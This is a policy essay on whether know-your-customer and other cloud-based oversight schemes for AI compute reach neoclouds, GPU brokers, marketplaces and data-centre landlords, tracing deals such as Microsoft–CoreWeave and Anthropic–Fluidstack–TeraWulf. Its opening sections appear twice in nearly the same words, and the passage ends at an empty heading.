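# Neoclouds, GPU Brokers and Smaller Compute Sellers: Whether Cloud-Based Oversight of AI Reaches Them

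## Who sells AI computing power and what oversight asks of the sellers

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), working together for weeks or months. Most developers rent these chips because they cannot build and run a data centre of that size. The industry calls the chips' processing power compute. Cloud-based oversight of AI is the idea that governments can monitor the most advanced systems through the companies that rent out compute, much as they use banks to detect money laundering.

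Two papers shaped the current idea of overseeing AI through the companies that sell computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States require these sellers to identify their largest customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) then proposed four broader roles for the sellers. Both papers focused mainly on a few very large cloud companies. Smaller and more specialised sellers have since taken a substantial share of the market, and it is unclear whether a duty written for Amazon or Microsoft would apply to them, or would do much good if it did.

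### The kinds of seller

The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, general cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offer storage, databases and ordinary computing alongside AI chips. A neocloud rents out AI chips and little else. CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put it in a top group with Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, and counted a couple of dozen newcomers below them, most with fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none yet running. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025) dates the word "neocloud" to late 2024, after both founding papers were published.

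Some sellers own no chips. A reseller or broker sells access to capacity that another company owns or operates, and a GPU marketplace is a website that matches owners with renters, often by the hour. ABI Research counts Vast.ai, a marketplace, among the firms with no physical infrastructure of their own. Patel and Nishball compare brokers to estate agents, but note that the customer may not be able to see the broker's cut. Resellers can also be large companies. Patel and Nishball estimate that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on neocloud GPUs in 2024, and it is a reseller of any of that capacity it passed on to its own customers.

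Data-centre landlords are the layer beneath all of these, supplying the building, electricity and cooling but usually not the chips. Equinix is one, and names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius among the companies with equipment in its buildings. According to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, many of the neoclouds' other landlords are converted bitcoin miners, including TeraWulf and Core Scientific. Their scarce asset is a working connection to the power grid.

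These labels describe a company's role in a particular transaction better than they describe the company itself. Patel and Nishball listed Meta, xAI, ByteDance and Tesla as owners of large GPU fleets that sold no AI cloud services in 2024. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would lease capacity from xAI, its direct competitor. By July, there were headlines that Meta might become a seller too (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, *Meta Compute*, 2026). There is also no settled count of sellers. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* puts the number of neoclouds at more than 100, with ten to fifteen at meaningful scale in the United States, while Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds.

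### Bare metal and managed services

What a seller can see depends a good deal on how it rents out the machine. Most of the trade that concerns regulators is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networks and chooses what software to run. In a managed cloud service, the seller runs its own layer of software, called a hypervisor, between the hardware and the customer to divide a server into virtual machines. The seller also uses it to handle security and networking, and can often use it to measure how heavily the hardware is used. With bare metal, the customer gets the whole physical server and is responsible for all the software on it.

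Heim and colleagues point out that a bare-metal seller still controls the network, so it can measure the traffic between servers, which rises and falls in characteristic patterns when a cluster is training a model. Patel and Nishball describe a separate management network through which the operator reinstalls operating systems and reads each server's temperature, fan speed and power draw. The seller also knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, because it bills for them. It tends to lose the readings that need privileged software on the server, such as how busy each processor core is. McKinsey finds that bare metal is the dominant model among neoclouds, so neoclouds usually lack these readings. Neither kind of seller normally sees the customer's code or data.

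### Why the seller

Computing power suits oversight because it is physical. Heim and colleagues give four reasons for overseeing it rather than the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms: a large cluster is hard to hide, its owner can deny people access, the chips can be counted, and few companies make or operate them. Working through a seller also helps because it serves several AI developers at once, so a regulator has fewer firms to deal with, and its billing records already distinguish large customers from small ones. At least in principle, sellers can also give governments a second source of information about AI companies, where governments would otherwise depend largely on what those companies report about themselves.

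Egan and Heim were also responding to a gap in US export controls, which kept Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but in 2023 did not stop them from renting those chips over the internet. They opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because a seller can end a rental at any time, which leaves the government in a stronger position than if the chip had been exported and could not be recalled.

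### The 2023 scheme

Egan and Heim proposed that sellers adopt banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The scheme would use a threshold measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They suggested setting it at roughly the amount behind GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time, and revising it as training methods improved. Because sellers bill by the chip-hour, they can estimate a customer's FLOP count from its bill without looking at anything confidential. Sellers would track the running total, with warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access.

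The check covers the company's registration, directors and senior managers, its stated purpose, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and, "where relevant", the sublessors of the compute. Including sublessors is important for sellers below the hyperscalers because it extends the check past the first contract to whoever rents next. After the check, the seller keeps records, watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose, shares information with other sellers to catch customers who split their orders, and reports to the government any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile.

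The standing objection to KYC for cloud companies is that it is incompatible with privacy regulation, a view that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Heim and colleagues reply that the customers in question are a small number of corporations, and that laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals. This reply seems right about usage records. It is less convincing about the identity check, because Egan and Heim's list includes personal data even when the customer is a corporation, such as the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of key personnel and owners.

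The banking precedent is also only partly reassuring. US banks had reporting duties from 1972, but Egan and Heim say regulators did not enforce them until 1985 and few banks complied. A single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

### The four roles

The 2023 scheme is mostly about identity, while Heim and colleagues ask what else a seller could do. They distinguish the roles of securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

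| Role | What the seller has to know | What the seller has to do | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Who can reach the hardware, in person or over the network | Guard buildings, firmware and networks against theft of models and data | Good enough against opportunists, not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Who the customer is, which chips it uses and for how long | Keep the records and supply them when the law requires | High, since sellers already hold most of the data |
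| Verifier | Whether the customer is who it claims to be, whether it is training or running a model, and how much compute it uses | Test the customer's statements and flag what does not fit | Likely for large jobs; not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | That a customer has broken a rule, from its own checks or from the authorities | Limit, suspend or end access | High for a whole account; not yet possible for one model within it |

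The important step is from the second role, record keeper, to the third, verifier. A record keeper only stores what its billing system already produces, whereas a verifier has to make a judgement. Suppose a developer declares that it trained several small models, which it need not report, rather than one large model, which it must. The verifier has to decide whether the pattern of chip use is consistent with that claim. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted AI jobs by type with 95% accuracy in research settings, but caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator.

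The difficulty with enforcement is authority. A seller can cut off an account with a few commands, but when the paper appeared, no US law explicitly required a seller to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) over the risk that someone might misuse it later.

### Which sellers the authors had in mind

Egan and Heim name Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, AWS and Oracle, and argue that the scheme would be cheap partly because companies of this kind can absorb the cost. Heim and colleagues also note that the most advanced research takes place at or with hyperscalers. But they read the privacy policies of CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda too, and interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They learned from the interviews that sellers often collect the technical data that verification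 would need. This evidence is useful but limited, and it comes from companies that existed before most of today's neoclouds opened.

The focus on size was reasonable given the US reporting threshold at the time, 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of that size would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Patel and Nishball report that most neocloud clusters being built in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. On the same estimate, a cluster of 2,048 would take about seven years to complete the run. The scheme could leave out a seller like that with little loss of oversight, unless customers found ways to combine computing power from several such sellers.

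The largest neoclouds are much harder to leave out, since some were already planning in 2024 for hundreds of thousands of newer chips for OpenAI. Yet the hyperscalers are still the usual examples. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would make KYC part of an international regime, names AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. More recent papers point out limits to oversight through sellers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that each seller's records cover only its own services, and that a customer refused by one seller can spread its work across others. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds oversight through intermediaries necessary but insufficient, partly because anyone can run a capable openly released model outside the few big clouds.

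### Three questions about a small seller

Whether small sellers are the weakest point in oversight depends on three separate questions, and a seller can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Does a duty bind the seller?
2. Can the seller know what it would have to report?
3. Can it afford to act on what it knows?

The first question is legal, and the answer depends on definitions. The customer-identification rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 covered American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers, but it is arguable whether that includes a marketplace that only introduces buyers to sellers or a landlord that only supplies power. The second question is about evidence, and the length of the chain of sellers matters as much as the technology. A reseller under a strict duty may know only the next company in the chain, while a neocloud under no duty may know exactly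 who is using its chips. US law has begun to address this problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers may now need to look into their customers' customers.

The founding papers cover the third question least, because it hardly arises for the companies they discuss. It does arise for neoclouds. McKinsey models a single Nvidia B200 chip over five years and finds an operating profit of about 8% of revenue, even if the owner borrows nothing to buy it. If the chip is in use less than 80% of the time, the return disappears. Patel and Nishball advise newcomers to save about 5% on each server by fitting a cheaper processor, halving the memory and leaving out two network cards. A company that budgets this tightly will notice the cost of a compliance team, and losing a customer will hurt it more. Heim and colleagues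 concede that new requirements could keep smaller firms out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers.

A specialist with a handful of large contracts, however, may know its customers far better than a hyperscaler knows its millions. Garfinkle (2025), in *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*, reported that one customer supplied more than half of CoreWeave's $1.9 billion in revenue. *Primary documents*, a third-party compilation of the company's filings, quotes an annual report figure of about 67% for Microsoft's share in 2025. No company would sign contracts of that size without knowing who the customer is. Egan and Heim themselves note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that sellers may already run something like a KYC check to make sure they get paid.

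I would not dismiss this, but it proves less than it seems to.

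## Who sells AI computing power and what oversight asks of the sellers

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Most developers rent these chips because they cannot build and run a data centre of that size themselves. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the industry calls the processing power they supply "compute". Cloud-based oversight of AI is the idea that governments can use the companies that rent out compute to monitor the most advanced AI systems, much as they use banks to detect money laundering.

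Two papers shaped the current idea of overseeing AI through the companies that sell computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States require compute sellers to identify their largest customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, then proposed four wider roles for the sellers. Both papers focused mainly on a few very large cloud companies. Smaller and more specialised sellers have since taken a good share of the market, and a duty that suits Amazon or Microsoft may not apply to them, or may do little good if it does.

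### The kinds of seller

The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, general cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offer storage, databases and ordinary computing alongside AI chips. A neocloud mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud by a wide margin. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it in a top group with Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, and counts a couple of dozen newcomers below them, most with fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none yet running. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025) dates the word "neocloud" to late 2024, after both founding papers were published.

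Some sellers own no chips. A reseller or broker sells access to capacity that another company owns or operates, and a GPU marketplace is a website that matches owners with renters, often by the hour. ABI Research lists Vast.ai, a marketplace, among the firms with no physical infrastructure of their own. Patel and Nishball compare brokers to estate agents and add that the customer may not be able to see the broker's cut. Resellers can also be large companies. Patel and Nishball estimate that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on neocloud GPUs in 2024, and it is a reseller of any of that capacity it passed on to its own customers.

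Data-centre landlords sit beneath all of these sellers, supplying the building, electricity and cooling but usually not the chips. One landlord, Equinix, lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius among the companies with a presence in its buildings. According to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, many of the neoclouds' other landlords, including TeraWulf and Core Scientific, are former bitcoin miners. These former miners' scarce asset is a working connection to the power grid.

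These labels describe a company's role in a particular transaction better than they describe the company. Patel and Nishball listed Meta, xAI, ByteDance and Tesla as owners of large GPU fleets that sold no AI cloud services in 2024. Contrary Research reports that in May 2026 Anthropic announced it would lease capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. By July, Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), in *Meta Compute*, were discussing headlines that Meta might become a seller too. There is also no settled count of sellers. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* puts the number of neoclouds at more than 100, with ten to fifteen of them at meaningful scale in the United States, while Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds.

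### Bare metal and managed services

What a seller can see depends a good deal on how it rents out the machine. The oversight proposals mainly concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs software it chooses. In a managed cloud service, the seller runs a hypervisor, a layer of software that sits between the hardware and the customer and divides a server into virtual machines. The seller uses the hypervisor to handle security and networking, and can often use it to measure how hard the hardware is working. With bare metal, the customer gets the whole physical server and is responsible for all the software on it.

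The bare-metal seller can still observe some of how its servers are used. Heim and colleagues point out that it controls the network, so it can measure the traffic between servers, which follows characteristic patterns when a cluster is training a model. Patel and Nishball describe a separate management network through which the operator reinstalls operating systems and reads each server's temperature, fan speed and power draw. The seller also knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, since it bills on that basis. It tends to lose the readings that need privileged software on the server itself, such as how busy each processor core is. Neither kind of seller normally sees the customer's code or data. McKinsey finds bare metal to be the dominant model among neoclouds, so they usually have the bare-metal seller's more limited view.

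### Why the seller

Compute suits oversight because it is physical. Heim and colleagues give four reasons for overseeing it rather than the other ingredients of AI: a large cluster is hard to hide, its owner can deny people access, chips are easy to count, and few companies make or operate them in large numbers. A compute seller also serves several AI developers at once, so a regulator has fewer firms to deal with, and its billing records already separate large customers from small ones. Sellers could, at least in principle, give governments a second source of information, where they would otherwise depend largely on what AI companies report about themselves.

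Another motive was a gap in US export controls, which kept Chinese companies from buying the best American chips. In 2023 nothing stopped the same companies from renting those chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because rentals leave the government in a stronger position than exports do. A seller can end a rental at any moment, but nobody can recall a chip after it has left the country.

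### The 2023 scheme

Egan and Heim's remedy was to borrow the banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The scheme uses a threshold in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They suggested setting it at roughly the amount used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time, and revising it as training methods improved. Sellers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's FLOP count from its bill without looking at anything confidential. The seller tracks the total, with warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the check loses access.

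The check covers the company's registration, directors and senior managers, stated purpose, and beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. It also covers, "where relevant", the sublessors of the compute. This matters a great deal for companies smaller than the hyperscalers because it extends the check beyond the first contract to whoever rents the compute next. After the check, the seller keeps records, watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose, shares information with other sellers to catch customers who split their orders, and reports to the government any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile.

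Privacy is the standing objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, for the view that KYC for cloud companies is incompatible with privacy regulation. Heim and colleagues reply that the customers affected are a small number of corporations, and that laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals. This reply seems right about usage records but is less convincing about identity checks, because Egan and Heim would have sellers collect the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of key personnel and owners. That is individuals' data even when the customer is a corporation.

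The banking precedent is also less reassuring than it sounds. US banks had reporting duties from 1972, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce them until 1985, and compliance was low. A single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

### The four roles

The 2023 scheme is mostly about identity, but Heim and colleagues ask what else a seller could do. The last column of the table gives their estimate of what was feasible in 2024.

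| Role | What the seller has to know | What the seller has to do | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Who can reach the hardware, in person or over the network | Guard buildings, firmware and networks against theft of models and data | Good enough against opportunists, not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Who the customer is, which chips it uses and for how long | Keep the records and supply them when the law requires | High, since sellers already hold most of the data |
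| Verifier | Whether the customer is who it claims to be, whether it is training or running a model, and how much compute it uses | Test the customer's statements and flag what does not fit | Likely for large jobs; not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | That a customer has broken a rule, from its own checks or from the authorities | Limit, suspend or end access | High for a whole account; not yet possible for one model within it |

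Moving from keeping records to verifying is a big step for a seller. Its billing system already produces the records, but verifying requires judgement. Suppose a developer declares that it used its chips to train several small models, which it need not report, rather than one large model, which it must. The seller has to decide whether the pattern of use is consistent with that. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted AI jobs by type with 95% accuracy in research settings, but caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator.

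The difficulty with enforcement is legal authority. A seller can easily cut off an account, but when the paper appeared, no US law explicitly required a seller to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) over the risk that someone might misuse it later.

### Which sellers the authors had in mind

Egan and Heim name Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, AWS and Oracle, and argue that the scheme would not be burdensome partly because companies of this kind can absorb the cost. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced research takes place at or with hyperscalers, but they also read the privacy policies of CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda. Between October 2023 and February 2024 they interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and learned that sellers often collect the technical data that verification would need. This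 evidence is useful but limited, and it predates much of the neoclouds' growth.

The focus on size was reasonable given the reporting threshold at the time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10^26 operations, and Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of that size would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Patel and Nishball report that most neocloud clusters being built in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. On the same estimate, a cluster of 2,048 would take about seven years. A regulator could leave such a seller out of the scheme with little loss of oversight, unless customers found ways to combine computing power from several of them.

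The largest neoclouds are much harder to leave out, since some were already planning in 2024 for hundreds of thousands of newer chips for OpenAI. Yet the hyperscalers are still the standard example. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would make KYC part of an international regime, gives AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as examples. More recent work is warier of relying on sellers for oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that each seller's records cover only that seller, and that a customer turned away by one company can spread its work over others. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds oversight through intermediaries necessary but insufficient, partly because capable models with openly available weights do not depend on a few big clouds.

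### Three questions about a small seller

Whether small sellers are the weakest part of oversight depends on three separate questions, and a seller can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Does a duty bind the seller?
2. Can the seller know what it would have to report?
3. Can it afford to act on what it knows?

Whether a seller has a legal duty depends on how the law defines the businesses it covers. The customer-identification rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 covered American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers and their foreign resellers. It is debatable whether that includes a marketplace that only introduces buyers to sellers, or a landlord that only supplies power.

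How much a seller can know about who uses its computing power depends as much on how many companies stand between them as on the technology. A neocloud may know exactly who is using its chips even if it has no duty to, while a reseller under a strict duty may know only the next company in the chain. Under the US remote access rule of November 2026, suppliers may now need to look into their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

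Whether a seller can afford to act is a real question for neoclouds, but it gets the least attention in the founding papers, which deal with companies that hardly face it. McKinsey's model estimates that a single Nvidia B200 chip earns an operating profit of about 8% of revenue over five years, even if the owner borrows nothing to buy it. If the chip is in use less than 80% of the time, returns go flat. Patel and Nishball advise newcomers to save about 5% on each server by fitting a cheaper processor, half the memory and plainer network cards. A company on such a tight budget will notice the cost of a compliance team, and losing a customer will hurt it more. Heim and colleagues do acknowledge that new requirements could keep smaller firms out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers.

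However, a specialist with a handful of large contracts may know its customers far better than a hyperscaler with millions of them. Garfinkle (2025), in *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*, reported that one customer supplied more than half of CoreWeave's $1.9 billion in revenue. According to the annual report quoted in *Primary documents*, a third-party compilation of the company's filings, Microsoft's share was about 67% for 2025. A seller knows who its customer is when it signs contracts of that size. Egan and Heim themselves note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that sellers may already run something like a KYC check to make sure they get paid.

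The contrast with the hyperscaler is weaker than it looks, though, because an order of that size involves negotiation wherever the customer places it. A hyperscaler's millions of small accounts don't matter if oversight concerns only the few customers that rent on a frontier scale. The argument also doesn't apply to a marketplace that rents out single GPUs by the hour. And when the large customer is itself a cloud company, the seller may not know who is using the chips. CoreWeave can be certain that it is dealing with Microsoft and still not know whose model is running. Having so few customers also makes it harder for a seller to act against any of them. On the 2025 figures, CoreWeave would lose about two-thirds of its revenue if it found a violation and suspended Microsoft's access.

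## Tracing a computing contract from chip to user

Each company in the chain contracts with the next one and keeps records about it, mostly so that it gets paid. It has little commercial reason to ask about the company after that. CoreWeave can therefore know Microsoft well and still not know who is using CoreWeave's chips. What an overseer could learn from a seller depends on the seller's place in the chain and on whether its records can be linked to those of the companies next to it.

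### The links in the chain

Nvidia designs most of the chips that neoclouds rent out, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Server makers build the chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies. In CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, three unnamed suppliers account for 23%, 20% and 17% of the company's purchases that year. CoreWeave buys by individual purchase order, so a server maker would know the buyer, the delivery address and the serial numbers.

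The customer renting the machines often has a say in these orders. CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs because its customers' contracts specify them, and it generally orders only what it needs to meet those contracts. For large deals, then, it usually knows who will rent the machines before it buys them. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some chip sellers now refuse to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies.

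The legal owner of the machines may be a company that most customers have never heard of. CoreWeave pays for most of its equipment with loans secured by the machines and by "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. The borrower in such loans is commonly a subsidiary that exists only to hold the machines and the customer contract. If the subsidiary defaults, the lender may have a claim only on that subsidiary, an arrangement known as non-recourse debt. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* puts CoreWeave's current debt in mid-2026 at $1.28 billion that is non-recourse and $6.23 billion for which the whole company is liable.

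A lender in this position has good reason to read the customer contract closely, because the customer's payments will repay the loan. The lender may therefore know more about the customer than the landlord does, but oversight proposals rarely mention lenders.

CoreWeave leases or licenses most of its data-centre space and warns investors that it does not control how these facilities operate. The landlord knows which company occupies the space and how much electricity it draws, but normally has no access to the machines. CoreWeave, as the operator, installs and maintains the machines and rents them to either the company that will use them (the tenant) or a reseller. When a lab trains a model, the tenant is also the final user. When the lab offers a finished model to the public, the final users are the people and businesses that send requests to the model.

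The table shows what each party would normally have on record about the next one. Individual contracts can ask for more.

| Who keeps the record, and about whom | Name | Owner | Hardware | Hours of use | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, about the server maker | Yes | Usually | Type and number of chips | No | Price of the chips |
| Server maker, about the chip owner | Yes | Sometimes | Serial numbers | No | Price of the servers |
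| Chip owner or its lender, about the operator | Yes, often the parent company | Yes | Every machine that secures the loan | Rarely | Loan or lease payments |
| Landlord, about the operator | Yes | Usually, from a credit check | Space and power, seldom the chips | No, only electricity | Rent and power bills |
| Operator, about a large customer | Yes | Usually | Exact machines | Hours reserved, and some measures of use | Yes |
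| Reseller, about the tenant | Yes | Varies widely | Type and number of chips | Hours billed | Yes |
| Marketplace, about the renter | Account name | Rarely | The listed machine | Start and end of each rental | Card or prepaid balance |
| Tenant, about the final user | Account name | Rarely | Not relevant | Requests to the model | Subscription or usage fee |

The operator is the first party in the chain to record hours of use. A large customer with a take-or-pay contract pays the same whether it uses the chips fully or leaves them idle, so Egan and Heim's method of estimating computation from the bill gives only an upper limit. The method works better for hourly rentals, where the customer usually stops paying when it stops using the machine.

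### Microsoft and CoreWeave

CoreWeave's revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. Microsoft accounted for 62% of 2024 revenue, or about $1.2 billion, and an unnamed company for another 15%, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's share rose to 67% in 2025, or about $3.4 billion.

The 2024 sum averages roughly $100 million a month, half of what Patel and Nishball thought Microsoft was spending on neocloud GPUs. Both figures may be right, because CoreWeave's revenue rose about eightfold that year, so the later months would have been far above the average. Microsoft may also have been renting from other neoclouds.

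Nvidia supplies the chips, CoreWeave borrows to buy the servers and houses them in buildings it mostly leases, and Microsoft rents the capacity. It is harder to trace who uses that capacity. Press reports since 2023 have said that Microsoft rented it partly to supply OpenAI, then its closest partner among the labs, but CoreWeave's revenue figures show only what Microsoft paid.

OpenAI has since become a direct customer too. According to CoreWeave (2025), OpenAI had committed up to about $22.4 billion to the company by November 2025, and Meta up to about $14.2 billion. Meta's order dates from September 2025 and runs to December 2031, according to the filings in *Primary documents*. If Microsoft was still passing capacity to OpenAI, some of OpenAI's work was running on CoreWeave's machines under Microsoft's name, and anyone adding up OpenAI's computing from CoreWeave's customer list would miss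 it.

Microsoft does the same with other neoclouds. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, announced in September 2025 that Microsoft would pay it about $17.4 billion through 2031 for capacity at a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. If Microsoft placed one lab's work with both companies, neither neocloud could work out the lab's total computing use.

Microsoft could work it out, so this is less alarming than it may sound. Microsoft is the kind of large, well-staffed company the 2023 scheme was written for, and it has its own contract with the lab. A regulator that asked both Microsoft and CoreWeave for their figures would be more likely to count the same chips twice than to miss them. Oversight would be much weaker if a small broker with no reporting duty were in Microsoft's place.

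Outsiders cannot always tell which hyperscaler is renting. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives mentioned a sixth contract with an unnamed "leading hyperscaler". They also said that nine of the company's ten largest customers held several contracts each, so a record of one contract may show only a small part of what a customer rents.

### Anthropic, Fluidstack and Google

Anthropic's arrangements with Fluidstack, a much smaller neocloud, divide the work differently. They also include a promise from Google to pay if certain companies in the chain cannot.

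In August 2025, Fluidstack agreed to lease more than 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity for ten years from TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, at its Lake Mariner site in New York. Blockworks' *Google involved in BTC miner TeraWulf’s ‘standout’ hosting deal* reported that Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and was to receive about 8% of TeraWulf's shares in return. TeraWulf expected about $370 million a year from the lease, so the guarantee covered nearly half of the ten-year total. Without it, TeraWulf would have relied on a young company to pay rent for a decade.

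In October 2025 the two companies set up a joint venture, again with Google's support, to build a 168 MW data centre in Abernathy, Texas. TeraWulf agreed in July 2026 to sell its 50.1% stake to an investor group led by Fluidstack. Fluidstack was both TeraWulf's tenant in New York and an owner of the building in Texas.

ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data*, an article on a Russian trade site, describes a deal in which Anthropic obtains Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), from the chip company Broadcom. Two cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, house the chips, and Fluidstack runs the infrastructure. A second ServerNews article, *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic*, puts the order at one million TPUs and says Fluidstack sets up and maintains the equipment on site.

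If this account is right, no company in the chain rents chips to Anthropic in the ordinary sense. Anthropic buys the chips, the miners supply buildings and power, and Fluidstack supplies labour and expertise. The suppliers may all know who the customer is, but a rule for companies that sell computing power might not cover any of them. Fluidstack also seems to sell capacity in the usual way. The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* mentions a $50 billion cloud deal between Anthropic and Fluidstack, but it is unclear how far this overlaps with the TPU arrangement.

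Anthropic has also begun to rent buildings directly. On 6 July 2026 TeraWulf announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic for a 401 MW campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. TeraWulf expects about $19 billion from the lease, with the first capacity ready in the second half of 2027, according to CNA's *TeraWulf jumps on $19 billion data center lease deal with Anthropic*. CNA's *TeraWulf gets credit backstop from Google for Anthropic data-center project* reported that TeraWulf said on 4 November that Google would support the financing of this site as well.

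At Lake Mariner, Google guarantees the rent that Fluidstack owes TeraWulf. In Kentucky, it guarantees TeraWulf's own borrowing and would become responsible for the debt if TeraWulf missed its payments. Fluidstack is not part of the Kentucky deal, although the landlord and the lab are the same. Google presumably examined who would occupy each building before it took on the risk. If so, it is another company with good information about the customer but no obvious place in a scheme for compute sellers.

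The direct lease is the more serious difficulty for cloud-based oversight, because when a lab rents the building and brings its own chips, there may be no cloud company to ask for information. ServerNews mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had signed more than ten letters of intent with data-centre builders. If many of these become leases, the only other company involved in more of Anthropic's computing will be a landlord, which can normally see little beyond how much power the chips use.

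### An unnamed tenant in Texas

Another of Anthropic's deals shows how late the final user can appear. In July 2026 Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centres, announced 15-year leases for a campus in Nueces County, Texas, with a tenant it described only as a "high-investment-grade company". The tenant was Nvidia. A few weeks later Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia is an investor, agreed to sell Anthropic about $35 billion of computing from the site, using chips it had bought from Nvidia. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal* counts three companies between Anthropic and its computers: Hut 8 builds and runs the data centre, Nvidia holds the lease, and Lambda sells the capacity.

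The evidence for the last link is weaker than for the TeraWulf lease. It comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and Reuters. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) attributes the deal to a source in its title. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the other three companies did not immediately respond.

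If a regulator had asked Hut 8 in July who would use the campus, Hut 8 could truthfully have answered "Nvidia", and a check on Nvidia's ownership and registration would have found nothing wrong. That answer would have been out of date within weeks. A check at signing works when the customer will use the space itself, but works badly when a company leases space in order to pass it on. Nvidia may do more of this. In July it announced a programme to give smaller cloud companies credit support in return for a share of their revenue, though it has reportedly paused parts of the programme.

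### How much frontier computing passes through neoclouds

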